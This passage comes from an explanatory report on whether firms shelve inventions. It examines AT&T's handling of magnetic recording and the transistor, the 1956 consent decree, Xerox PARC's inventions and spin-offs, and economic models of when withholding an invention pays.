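Wu writes that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage, but the order may have been narrower. Clark, whom Wu quotes, says the company "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from developing it. According to Recording History, Bell Labs eventually found a small market for its tape recorders, although it let the steel-tape technology languish. AT&T probably closed off the consumer market without giving up every other use.

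### How much did the public lose?

Wu's account exaggerates AT&T's hold over the technology. Hickman had improved a Danish machine that was more than 30 years old, though Wu's column calls Hickman's magnetic tape "something new to the world." German engineers were working on tape at about the same time. In the 1930s, the electrical company AEG and the chemical company IG Farben developed a plastic tape with a magnetic coating, which was lighter and cheaper than steel.

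Americans also got magnetic recorders without AT&T's help. During the Second World War, the government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to develop and supply recorders for the military. According to Saunders and Levine, this work stimulated postwar consumer demand, which AT&T's competitors met. German tape technology also reached the United States after the war. AT&T's order therefore probably delayed the American public's access to recorders in general by about a decade at most. Clark (1993), a conference paper, attributes the slow growth of magnetic recording in the United States to broader social and economic factors.

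The "60 years" in Wu's title is roughly how long Hickman's work stayed unknown, from 1934 until Clark found his notebook in the Bell archives in the early 1990s, but the public waited about 19 years for the product. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections*, citing Clark's article, dates the first US sales of magnetic answering machines to 1953. Smithsonian magazine says that AT&T offered the technology 17 years after the 1934 trial, which would be about 1951, but the 1953 date has the clearer source.

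By that time AT&T had less reason to refuse. Other companies were selling recorders, and callers could no longer assume that nobody was recording them. This fits the test of what would have to change before a firm would sell. Even so, answering machines did not sell widely until the 1980s, and for much of the intervening period AT&T limited what customers could connect to the telephone line.

### The ban on attachments

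AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment affected answering machines well before Hickman's machine existed. From the early 1920s, Americans could buy answering machines that recorded on phonographs, but AT&T's opposition limited them to private telephone systems inside large firms. For some years AT&T and its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also specifically prohibited answering machines from other makers.

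Companies could sell tape recorders to radio stations, offices and the army without asking AT&T, but answering machines had to connect to AT&T's lines. AT&T could therefore keep answering machines away from ordinary customers even though it couldn't stop the spread of magnetic recording.

Two small products did the most to weaken the rule. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. The FCC sided with AT&T against its maker in 1955, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956, reasoning that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and did not harm the public. The Carterfone, invented by Thomas Carter, let people on two-way radios talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T's ban on such devices was unlawful.

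AT&T still made connection difficult by requiring customers to put a protective device between its lines and other companies' equipment, until the FCC replaced this requirement in the 1970s with a system for approving equipment. When the Department of Justice sued AT&T in 1974, one of its charges was that the company had refused to connect telephone equipment that Western Electric had not made, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

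### Slowness and shelving

Wu lists fiber optics, mobile telephones, fax machines and speakerphones among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market out of similar fears. The evidence for fear is not equally strong in each case. In *Mother of Invention*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Jon Gertner's history of Bell Labs, Edward Tenner writes that AT&T was slow to see the value of fiber optics partly because it had bet on hollow pipes called waveguides. It believed they were a more practical way to carry long-distance calls and the signals of its video telephone, the Picturephone. AT&T misjudged the technology while it was spending money to replace its own system.

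AT&T also turned down packet switching, which divides messages into small blocks and is the basis of the internet. The engineer Paul Baran spent years in the 1960s trying to persuade the company to adopt it. He recalled that its engineers thought nobody outside the Bell System knew anything. His account suggests that arrogance mattered more than fear of losing existing income, although he was describing people who had rejected his idea.

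Unused patents do not settle the question either. An FCC investigation in 1934 reported that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. The unused share, 54 percent, is not very far above the 45 percent that Walsh and colleagues found among modern patents. Magnetic recording stands out because AT&T's managers wrote down why they opposed it.

Saunders and Levine make a stronger claim about wireless telephones, which they say AT&T suppressed for over four decades. In 1909 John Carty, an AT&T engineer, urged the company to research wireless because radio might otherwise become a competitor. Under a 1926 agreement with the main radio companies, AT&T left broadcasting and received exclusive rights to their patents on two-way wireless telephony. Saunders and Levine "suspect" that AT&T then held wireless back to protect its investment in wires and to avoid encouraging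 new competitors. The agreement did reduce competition, but the motive is an inference, not supported by anything like the memoranda that Clark found.

### Why AT&T shared the transistor

A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor that can amplify an electric current or switch it on and off. It does the job of a vacuum tube but is smaller and uses much less power. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented it at Bell Labs in 1947 and 1948 and applied for patents in June 1948. Watzinger and colleagues write that Bell, the military and other researchers immediately understood how important it was.

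On 14 January 1949 the government filed an antitrust suit against AT&T and Western Electric. It accused them of monopolizing telephone equipment by using exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents. The government wanted to split Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies. It also wanted to make the Bell System buy equipment through competitive bidding and license all its patents at reasonable royalties.

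AT&T's managers decided it was a bad time to charge high prices for a new invention, so they offered everyone transistor licenses on the same terms and taught buyers how to use the technology. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium that included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Thirty companies then bought licenses.

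Each licensee paid $25,000 in advance, which AT&T credited against later royalties. The royalty was 5 percent of the selling price in 1950 and 2 percent from 1953. At 2 percent, the advance covered the first $1.25 million of transistor sales. Tenner calls the advance almost a token amount, given the cost of developing the transistor and the profits others could make.

The lawsuit was probably the main reason for this generosity, but there were others. Jack Morton, who led Bell Labs' effort to produce transistors in quantity, argued for sharing them because the Bell System would benefit from improvements made elsewhere. Tenner thinks AT&T's managers saw the company as a public resource because it was a monopoly. Watzinger and colleagues say the historical records don't make AT&T's reasons entirely clear.

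Licensing the transistor also put little of AT&T's existing income at risk. Transistors seemed likely to improve the telephone network, and a licensee could use them in radios, hearing aids or computers without taking telephone customers from AT&T. Even a licensee that designed a better telephone could not connect it to the Bell System's lines. By contrast, magnetic recording had seemed to threaten telephone calls, the source of most of AT&T's revenue.

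### The companies that used it

Other companies built much of the transistor industry, often with people who had worked at Bell Labs. Gordon Teal, who had found a way to improve the transistor's performance, left in 1953 for Texas Instruments, which was then small. Shockley left to found Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956, with support from Beckman Instruments. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, considered the 1949 antitrust suit one of the most important events in the industry's history because it allowed independent semiconductor companies "to really get started". He directly linked Bell Labs' liberal licensing to the decisions of people like Teal and Shockley to leave.

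Watzinger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the licenses. They identified 329 Bell Labs patents by the transistor's inventors, their close colleagues or their co-inventors. Other companies' patents began to cite these patents more often in 1953, and the total increase was 52 percent relative to similar patents from other owners. The researchers warn against taking this number at face value, because the transistor was so exceptional that interest in it might have grown faster than interest in any comparison patent even without the licenses.

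The timing suggests that access and training mattered more than price. Citations did not rise much further when the transistor patents became free in 1956. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022) conclude that the symposia and the licenses both played important roles in the transistor's spread, and that a later cut in royalties did not lead to further increases.

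### The 1956 consent decree

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties to anyone who applied. The only exceptions were the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to exchange patents with AT&T. The company could still charge reasonable royalties for later patents. The decree also barred it from every business except telecommunications. In total, 7,820 patents became free to license, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired patents in the United States.

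AT&T kept Western Electric, the part of the company the government had set out to remove. The Department of Defense had lobbied hard for AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. In 1953 or 1954 Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the company to suggest concessions it could make "with no real injury". AT&T proposed compulsory licensing of its patents in the spring of 1954, and the government eventually accepted a decree along those lines.

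AT&T therefore volunteered to give up exclusive control of its technology to keep its control of the telephone equipment market. Investors seem to have approved. In early 1954, as AT&T and the Attorney General discussed a settlement, its shares rose about 11 percent relative to those of the other companies in the Dow Jones index. But in 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

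### What happened when the patents became free

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. They measured follow-on invention by counting citations, because a new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those have become free to use. The measure is rough, partly because patent examiners add some citations.

The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical class and number of citations by 1949. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, when the lawsuit began, so that AT&T could not have changed what it patented in response.

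Other companies cited the Bell patents and the comparison patents about equally often until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, they cited each Bell patent an average of 0.135 times a year. Based on the comparison patents, the estimated rate without the decree is 0.115. The difference is an increase of 17 percent, or nearly 1,000 extra citations across all 7,820 patents over the six years.

The increase was much larger for newcomers than for established companies:

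| Who cited the Bell patents | Change in citations, 1955 to 1960 |
|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | Up 17 percent |
| Young, small companies and individual inventors | Up 32 percent |
| Larger or older companies | Up about 6 percent |
| Four companies that already shared patents with AT&T | No detectable change |

Newcomers had the most to gain from free licenses. Before the decree, AT&T charged 1 to 6 percent of the selling price. Companies that licensed their own patents in return got lower rates, but young companies had few patents to offer.

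RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph already shared patents with AT&T, so the decree gave them nothing new. If Bell's technology had simply become more fashionable in the late 1950s, they should have cited it more often too. The rise also did not come from former Bell employees taking ideas to new employers. Citations by those employees and their co-inventors went down, so the extra citations came from people with no connection to Bell.

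The 17 percent figure comes from the 2017 working paper. In the abstract of their 2020 article, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues report a lasting increase in innovation but give no percentage. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of that article, values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in the working paper. These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made the new inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

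### Why telephone equipment was different

Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. About 42 percent of the free patents were mainly useful to the telephone and telegraph equipment industry, which the lawsuit was about. The researchers conclude that the decree did not increase follow-on innovation in that industry.

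This result is weaker than it sounds, because the working paper measures the number of extra citations, and inventors in telecommunications already made relatively few. Among young, small companies and individual inventors, citations rose by an estimated 0.011 per patent a year outside telecommunications and 0.003 within it. Both are increases of about a third over what each group would otherwise have cited. But the telecommunications estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is poor evidence for or against an increase.

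There are better reasons to think that free patents did little for makers of telephone equipment. AT&T's regional companies were by far the largest customers for that equipment, and they bought it from Western Electric. They also refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. A rival could use Bell's patents to design a better telephone and still have almost nobody to sell it to, as a witness told Congress after the decree. Stanley Barnes, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had warned in 1954 that licensing on reasonable terms would be "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was already too far ahead for competitors to catch up that way.

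In other industries AT&T had patents but no control over customers. Once it stopped charging for the patents, anyone could build on them and sell the result. The decree also barred AT&T from those markets, so newcomers did not have to worry that it would start competing with them.

If control of the market held back telephone equipment, removing that control should have helped. The government tried this through its second antitrust suit, filed in 1974. On 1 January 1984 AT&T had to give up its regional telephone companies, which became seven independent businesses free to buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from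 7 to 31 percent.

Other firms accounted for the whole increase in patenting. Patenting by AT&T and the other former Bell System companies fell by about 24 percent, although they produced as many top inventions as before. Research spending in the telecommunications industry also jumped after the breakup, which suggests that companies were not just filing patents more readily. The share of equipment that the regional companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

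## Did Xerox waste what its Palo Alto laboratory invented?

Xerox wasted some of what its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) invented in the 1970s, but it earned billions of dollars from one invention, the laser printer. It also began selling a computer with windows and a mouse in 1981, three years before Apple's Macintosh, but few customers wanted it at its price. Xerox's most expensive mistakes involved a way of networking computers and a language for describing printed pages. Researchers took this work to new companies, and by June 2000 two of them were each worth more than Xerox.

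Xerox's managers mostly could not see how a company that rented out copiers would make money from PARC's inventions. They don't seem to have feared the inventions, whereas AT&T shelved magnetic recording because its managers feared it would hurt the telephone business.

### The copier that made Xerox rich

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, trace the company's later decisions to its first great success, the Model 914 copier. In 1959 Xerox was a small firm called Haloid. The 914 made high-quality copies on plain paper but cost about $2,000 to build. Other companies sold office copiers for about $300 and charged a high markup on special paper and supplies. The 914 cost about as much per copy to run as its competitors, so Haloid could not recover the cost of the machine by charging more for supplies. Kodak, General Electric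 and IBM all declined to market it, and IBM's consultants concluded that it had "no future" in office copying.

Haloid launched the 914 itself and rented it out instead of selling it. A customer paid $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, plus four cents for each further copy, and could cancel with 15 days' notice. A typical copier of the time made 15 to 20 copies a day, but customers averaged 2,000 a day on the 914. At that rate, a machine brought in about $1,600 over 20 working days, so it earned back its manufacturing cost in little more than a month, leaving aside service and supplies. The company's revenue grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

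Because Xerox earned money on every copy, its managers wanted fast machines that rarely broke down. David Kearns, a later chief executive, wrote that when a copier was slow, "that was money plucked out of our pocket". Xerox neglected small, slow copiers. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission then forced it to license its patents, and Japanese manufacturers entered the market with small machines.

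### What PARC built

By the end of the 1960s, Xerox's copier revenue was growing more slowly. Peter McColough, who became chief executive in 1968, wanted the company to move into what he called "The Architecture of Information". In 1969 he bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars, and in 1970 he founded PARC to develop new technology. Xerox gave PARC's researchers generous budgets and few instructions. *A History of Silicon Valley* adds that it was a good time to hire, because the federal government was cutting its research staff and computer scientists struggled to raise money to start companies.

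The laboratory's best-known invention was the Alto, a personal computer that showed text and pictures in windows and let the user point at them with a mouse. The first one appeared in March 1973. Xerox built about 2,000 Altos but sold none to the public, according to *One Lab Invented The Modern Computer And Sold Almost None Of It*. In May 1973 two PARC researchers, Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs, first ran Ethernet, which connects computers in a building by cable so that they can share files and printers.

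Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer, invented the laser printer in the late 1960s at Xerox's older research center in Webster, New York (Wladawsky-Berger, 2012), and developed it further at PARC. It uses a laser to draw a page from a computer on the light-sensitive drum of a copier, which then prints it. PARC later added Interpress, a page-description language, which is a set of instructions that tells a printer what to draw on a page, including the shapes of the letters.

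### The laser printer and the Star

Xerox began selling a high-speed laser printer in 1977. It suited the company well because large organizations could use it to print in great volume, just as they used its copiers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe it as a large and profitable new business. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, quoted on ETHW, a wiki on the history of engineering, says that the printer made billions and paid for every other PARC project many times over. His claim is not an accounting figure, but if it is even roughly right, PARC as a whole was a good investment.

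Xerox did not do nearly as well with computers. Scientific Data Systems failed, and Xerox closed it in 1975, two years after the first Alto. Xerox set up an office products division in Dallas, which sold a stand-alone word processor. Corporate executives resisted selling PARC's more advanced machines. In 1979 Xerox finally offered a system that used Ethernet to link word processors and printers, and in 1981 it launched the Star, an office workstation based on PARC's research.

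Each Star workstation cost $16,995. Three of them, with the network and shared printer they needed, cost more than $100,000, about twice the price of the workstations alone. Customers could not add other companies' equipment or software. Xerox sold the system mainly to Fortune 1000 companies through its own sales force and serviced it with its own staff, much as it did with copiers.

Xerox chose a poor way to sell a new kind of computer, because a company had to spend a great deal on the Star before learning how useful it was. By contrast, an office manager could rent a 914 copier for a month to see whether people used it. A business could also try IBM's personal computer, introduced in August 1981, one desk at a time.

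Price was a problem for Apple too. Its first computer with windows and a mouse, the Lisa, cost $9,995 in 1983 and sold poorly. The Macintosh followed a year later at $2,495. In 1981, the parts for a computer of this kind were probably still too expensive for most offices, whichever company sold it, and an Alto would have been even harder to sell in 1975. Xerox could have learned from selling a few thousand Altos in the 1970s, but it probably did not miss a mass market.

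Other accounts put more weight on the company's management. strategy+business's *Putting Ideas to Work* says that senior managers were preoccupied with defending their copiers against Japanese competitors. It also describes bad relations between PARC and headquarters. Some of PARC's young researchers told executives they weren't worth talking to. One executive complained that PARC was "a head" without a body, because nobody had the job of turning its work into a business. These problems probably delayed the Star, but they don't explain why Xerox designed and priced it as it did.

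### What Apple took in 1979

Steve Jobs visited PARC in December 1979 because Xerox wanted to invest in Apple. Apple let Xerox buy 100,000 shares for about $1 million, and in return PARC showed Apple's people its work. Apple went public a year later, so *How Apple made the mouse* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) argues that Jobs paid for the ideas. Xerox's shares were eventually worth about $50 million.

Apple took from Xerox the idea of a computer that people operate by pointing at things on a screen, but not a finished design. The mouse was originally the idea of Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, who thought of it in the mid-1960s, before Xerox worked on it. His version was bulky, with what looked like steel roller-skate wheels, according to coldewey.cc's *Creation Myth*, which reproduces part of Gladwell's 2011 article on the subject.

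The mouse changed a great deal at each stage. Wladawsky-Berger writes that PARC made it work with the rest of the Alto, but that its version was expensive and needed an expert user. According to Gladwell, quoted in MacDailyNews' *How Apple made the computer mouse* (2011), PARC's mouse cost $300 and had three buttons and a ball held by bearings, while Apple's cost $15 and had one button and a ball that rolled freely. Apple also let users move things by dragging them across the screen. An ordinary buyer would have noticed all of these differences.

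Three members of PARC's staff replied to Gladwell in 2011. Xconomy's *PARC Fires Back at New Yorker, Claiming Old Apple Legend Misses Point* reports that they accepted the story of Xerox giving away the personal computer as basically true. But they argued that a laboratory has to invent many things like the Alto to find one as profitable as the laser printer. They were advertising PARC to outside clients at the time, so they had a reason to defend its methods, but the laser printer's sales support their argument.

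### Ethernet and page description leave Xerox

Metcalfe grew impatient with Xerox's indecision and left in January 1979. That June he founded 3Com to sell computer networking equipment. Xerox held four strong patents on Ethernet and licensed them to him for a one-time fee of $1,000. AT&T had charged $25,000 in advance to license the transistor in 1952.

Xerox set the low price deliberately because it needed help from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), where Metcalfe was now a consultant, to connect its printers and workstations to DEC's minicomputers. Xerox, DEC and the chipmaker Intel then agreed on an open standard for Ethernet, which any manufacturer could follow. This was unusual in 1979, when computer companies guarded their designs closely, but it was sensible for a company that wanted to sell more printers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom infer from the terms that Xerox's managers saw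 little or no value in any other business that Ethernet might create.

Metcalfe did not find that business immediately. 3Com's first products connected DEC minicomputers, a market in which a rival company, Ungermann-Bass, sold far more. Metcalfe avoided committing to that market because he was sure that computers would soon be on every office desk. After the IBM personal computer appeared, 3Com sold cards that connected it to an Ethernet network. Metcalfe had expected to need his own sales force. But he and his wife had compiled a directory of independent companies that sold networks, and hundreds of people paid $125 for a copy. He realized that these companies could sell 3Com's products, and 3Com distributed through them.

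Two PARC researchers, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, wanted to make Interpress an open standard like Ethernet, so that any company's printer could use it. Robert Adams, who ran Xerox's printing division, replied that he could not see how Xerox would make money if it gave the technology away. After more than a year of debate, Warnock and Geschke left and founded Adobe in December 1982 to sell a similar language, PostScript.

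Adobe nearly made Xerox's mistake. Its founders planned to sell complete publishing systems, including computers and printers. Gordon Bell, Geschke's former teacher and a leading engineer at DEC, advised them not to build the whole system. Jobs asked them to sell Apple only the software. They refused, so he asked for a license instead, and they agreed. Adobe then licensed PostScript and its fonts to Apple, Hewlett-Packard and other manufacturers.

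### The business-model explanation

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom explain these events by Xerox's business model. By "business model" they mean a firm's answers to practical questions: who its customers are, what it does for them, how they pay, what it costs to serve them, what the firm makes itself and what it leaves to partners, and how it will stay ahead of competitors.

They argue that a technology's value depends on how a firm sells it. The 914 looked worthless as a machine to sell but made a fortune when the company rented it out. When a business model succeeds on that scale, managers come to rely on it to recognize a good business. Xerox's managers had learned to look for complete systems, built from the company's own technology, that they could sell directly to large organizations. So they valued Ethernet and Interpress as parts of such systems, but not as separate products.

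Researchers who left Xerox could sell these inventions in another way. However, they often began with the same assumptions, and some of them changed their plans only after dealing with customers, investors and other companies. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom compare six ventures:

| Venture | First plan | What it ended up selling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com (1979) | Network equipment, with its own sales force | Cards for IBM personal computers, through independent sellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
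| Metaphor (1982) | Complete systems for searching company databases | The same | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe (1982) | Complete publishing systems | Licenses for PostScript and fonts | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics (1985) | Complete fiber-optic networks | Equipment that ran Ethernet on copper wires already installed for IBM networks | Successful |
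| Documentum (1990) | None until the founders had spent six months on research, partly with customers | Document software for machines that customers already owned | Worth $323 million on its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks (1992) | Complete electronic whiteboards | The same | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Adobe and Metaphor make the most useful comparison. People from Xerox founded both companies at about the same time, and both planned to sell complete systems. David Liddle, a founder of Metaphor, said he had no choice, because there were no standards or packaged software in 1982 and only a knowledgeable sales force could explain the product. John Warnock, a founder of Adobe, thought Metaphor "took the Xerox business model with them". Adobe had no standards to rely on either, which weakens Liddle's defense, but a company probably needed more explanation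 before buying a database system than a printer maker needed before licensing fonts.

Six cases can't prove the argument. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose them for variety and say the six do not represent all of Xerox's spin-offs. They also warn against the circular reasoning of calling a business model good because the company succeeded. Some ventures that tried a new model failed anyway. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom only conjecture that revising a first plan gives a venture more chances to discover what its technology is worth.

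Their explanation is stronger for Xerox's own behavior. Adams objected to an open Interpress because he could not see how it would make money. The small copiers are further evidence, because Xerox overlooked a business in its own industry, whose technology its managers understood very well. Kodak's managers, by contrast, spent decades looking for a way to profit from digital pictures but found none as profitable as film.

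### Thirty-five companies

The charge that Xerox "fumbled the future" comes from the title of a 1988 book by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander about the Alto and the personal computer. Chesbrough (2003) supports it in *The Era of Open Innovation*, where he gives Ethernet and PARC's windows as the classic examples of "false negatives", projects that seem unpromising but turn out to be very valuable, and says they "languished" inside Xerox. In a note to the same article, however, he cites his own research for the opposing view that managers consciously ushered such technologies out of the company.

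In that research he counted 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's laboratories between 1979 and 1998. Each had to be a new legal entity, use technology that Xerox had worked on for at least a year, and employ at least one researcher who had left with it. Xerox's policy toward many of these companies was at first mostly to let people leave, as it did with Metcalfe. In 1989 it set up a venture fund, Xerox Technology Ventures, to invest in promising technologies. In 1996 it merged the fund into a new organization that typically kept 80 percent of each company's stock and reserved the rest for the managers.

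Documentum shows how well this could work. Xerox's venture fund invited the two founders to study PARC's technology for six months, and a Xerox customer survey helped them see that large organizations struggled to manage their documents. They sold their software partly through Xerox's sales force. But they had to discard all of PARC's document-management code and rewrite the program, because PARC had designed its software for special hardware that customers did not own. Xerox held more than 30 percent of the company when it went public, a stake worth at least $97 million after the first day of trading. Estimates of Xerox's return from the whole fund, after the partners' share, range from $219 million to $300 million.

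Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, found that the 35 companies tended to perform worse when Xerox initially owned a larger share of them. He blames the way Xerox managed them, not its ownership as such. Companies with more venture capitalists on their boards did better, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. His interviews suggested that Xerox's practices kept the companies looking for customers close to its existing business. The statistics are less conclusive, because venture capitalists try to pick the most promising companies and Xerox may have kept large stakes in those that nobody else wanted.

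Leaving Xerox may also have changed how researchers worked. *Cool Again! Spin-Outs and the Rejuvenation of Old-Timers* (Cirillo, Valentini and Brusoni, 2011) compared 136 inventors who moved to Xerox's spin-offs with 226 of their co-inventors who stayed. Those who moved later patented more in new technical fields, especially if they had been at Xerox for a long time. They may already have been more open to new ideas, although the study used several statistical methods to allow for this.

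After 1979, Xerox's managers usually knew that a technology was leaving and had decided that it did not belong in the company, so "fumbled" is a poor description of most of what Xerox did. Some of these decisions were still mistakes, since Xerox badly underestimated Ethernet and PostScript.

### What Xerox could have earned

The Alto comes closest to having been shelved. Xerox's own staff used it for years, but the company never offered it for sale, and the first comparable product came eight years after the first Alto. However, the Alto was a research computer and would have needed much more work before customers could use it. Xerox could have done more with the Star, which it sold in the wrong form at too high a price, and with Interpress, which it used only in its own products. Ethernet is harder to classify, because Xerox sold it within its own systems and deliberately shared it with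 others, but kept almost nothing from the resulting business. The laser printer was a clear success.

In June 2000, 3Com and Adobe were together worth more than $32 billion, about two and a half times Xerox's value of roughly $13 billion. This comparison exaggerates what Xerox lost. Internet stocks had peaked only three months earlier, and 3Com still owned most of Palm, a maker of handheld organizers whose value owed little to Ethernet. Xerox also could not have created all this value by keeping the technology. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think a business like 3Com's was unlikely to develop inside Xerox, and Adobe's business depended on selling to Xerox's competitors.

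A better estimate assumes that Xerox had kept 30 percent of both companies, as it later did with Documentum. Those stakes would have been worth nearly $10 billion at June 2000 prices, about three-quarters of Xerox's own value. This is still a generous upper limit, because new investors would have reduced Xerox's share and Xerox could not have known which of its 35 spin-offs would succeed.

Jobs's much larger claim, that Xerox could have dominated the computer industry, assumes the company would have kept the profits from personal computers. IBM launched a successful personal computer, but Intel and Microsoft took much of the business. Xerox had less experience with computers than IBM and had already closed one computer company.

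Xerox also could not count on patent licensing to make up the difference. In 2002 it turned PARC into a separate subsidiary that planned to support itself with royalties. According to Management Innovation eXchange's *Innovation as business*, the plan failed mainly because the market for patent licenses was unpredictable and royalties were slow to arrive. In 2023 Xerox donated PARC to the nonprofit institute SRI International, according to *Xerox Donates Storied PARC Technology Incubator to SRI* (Bsales, 2023). SRI was formerly the Stanford Research Institute, where Engelbart had thought of the mouse.

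## When does it pay a firm to keep an invention off the market?

Keeping an invention off the market pays if rivals are unlikely to produce it soon, if the firm can stop them from selling it, or if selling it would cost the firm more than it earned. Otherwise the firm usually does better to sell, even if the new product reduces income from the old one. Economists have worked out parts of this answer since the 1960s. Surveys of inventors and records of drug development give some idea of how often firms leave inventions unused on purpose.

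### Three economic arguments

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of cannibalization in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He compared what a cheaper production method is worth to a monopolist and to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and would earn 130 with the new method. It gains only 30, because the new profit replaces the old one. The outsider has no old profit to lose, and can collect all 130 in royalties if the new method is good enough to make the old one uncompetitive. With a smaller improvement the outsider collects less, but Arrow proved that this is still more than the monopolist would gain.

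Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in a monopolized industry. He counted a market that newcomers could enter with their own inventions as closer to competition. His argument therefore explains why a secure monopolist may be slow to innovate, but not what a leading firm should do when a rival is close behind. It also concerns production methods rather than new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that for new products the monopolist can instead have the stronger incentive to innovate, since it can sell the old and new versions side by side, whereas a newcomer has to compete with whoever sells the old one.

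In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist facing a possible rival. If a monopolist earns 100 a year and another company patents a substitute for its product, competition might cut the monopolist's profit to 40 and earn the newcomer 35. The patent is then worth 35 a year to the newcomer but 60 to the monopolist, which can therefore afford to spend more to get it first. The monopolist usually has this advantage because two competing firms together tend to earn less than one monopolist. Creane and Miyagiwa, in *Forgoing invention to deter entry*, note that Gilbert and Newbery's result holds even if the new technology is worse than the one the monopolist already uses. In that case, the monopolist's only use for the patent is to keep the newcomer out.

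Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that their argument assumes firms cannot sell their patents. If they can, he argued, a newcomer that is better at research than the monopolist always gets the patent first. But the public may be no better off, because the monopolist could buy the patent and leave it unused.

The other objection is that real research is much less predictable than Gilbert and Newbery's model assumes. In their model, the firm that spends more is sure to finish first, and according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead is enough to shut out a rival. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) treats invention as uncertain and reaches the opposite conclusion. The established firm spends less on the invention than its challenger,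 and so patents it less than half the time. This resembles Arrow's argument, since the established firm keeps its old profit until somebody succeeds and so has less to gain from hurrying. Reinganum concluded that lasting monopolies are much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's work had suggested.

Reinganum's model better describes a race that nobody has won yet. A firm deciding whether to shelve an invention already has it, so it needs to know how soon rivals will match the invention and whether the firm can stop them from selling their versions.

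A monopolist may also give up a better technology to keep a newcomer out. In Creane and Miyagiwa's model, the newcomer can enter only with the monopolist's existing technology, for example after its patent expires. Production costs vary unpredictably, but they rise and fall together for firms that use the same technology. When the newcomer's costs are low and it wants to produce a lot, the monopolist is also producing a lot, so the newcomer's output varies less than it would if the monopolist had switched. A firm's profit before entry costs equals the square of its output, so variation raises its average profit. For example, outputs of 2 and 4 give an average profit of 10, while two outputs of 3 give 9. Keeping the old technology can therefore make entry slightly less profitable. This changes the newcomer's decision only if entry was a close call, so it's probably a rare reason for shelving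 an invention.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model puts the main considerations together. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A firm has a finished product that it can release now or withhold until a rival releases something comparable. It earns M a year while withholding, R a year if it releases first, and F a year once a rival has released first. M is larger than R if the new product would cannibalize the old one, and R is larger than F if being first gives a lasting advantage. The firm discounts future earnings at a yearly interest rate r. Rivals arrive at a yearly rate h, so the average wait for a rival is four years if h is 0.25 and four months if h is 3.

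By withholding for another year, the firm gains M − R. But it also runs a risk, h, that a rival will release first, which would cost it R − F in every later year. A yearly loss that never ends is worth (R − F) / r today. Withholding therefore pays if M − R is greater than h(R − F) / r, or, multiplying both sides by r, if

r(M − R) > h(R − F).

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year while it withholds an invention, 80 a year if it releases the invention, and 30 a year if a rival releases first. Withholding gains the firm 20 a year. If a rival releases first, the firm loses 50 a year forever, which is worth 500 today at an interest rate of 10 percent. The yearly gain of 20 exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of a rival releasing first is below 4 percent a year. Withholding therefore pays only if the firm expects to stay ahead for more than 25 years on average.

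Comparing total values gives the same answer. Releasing now is worth 80 / 0.10 = 800. Withholding is worth about 883 if the yearly rate of arrival is 2 percent, exactly 800 if it is 4 percent, and 650 if it is 10 percent.

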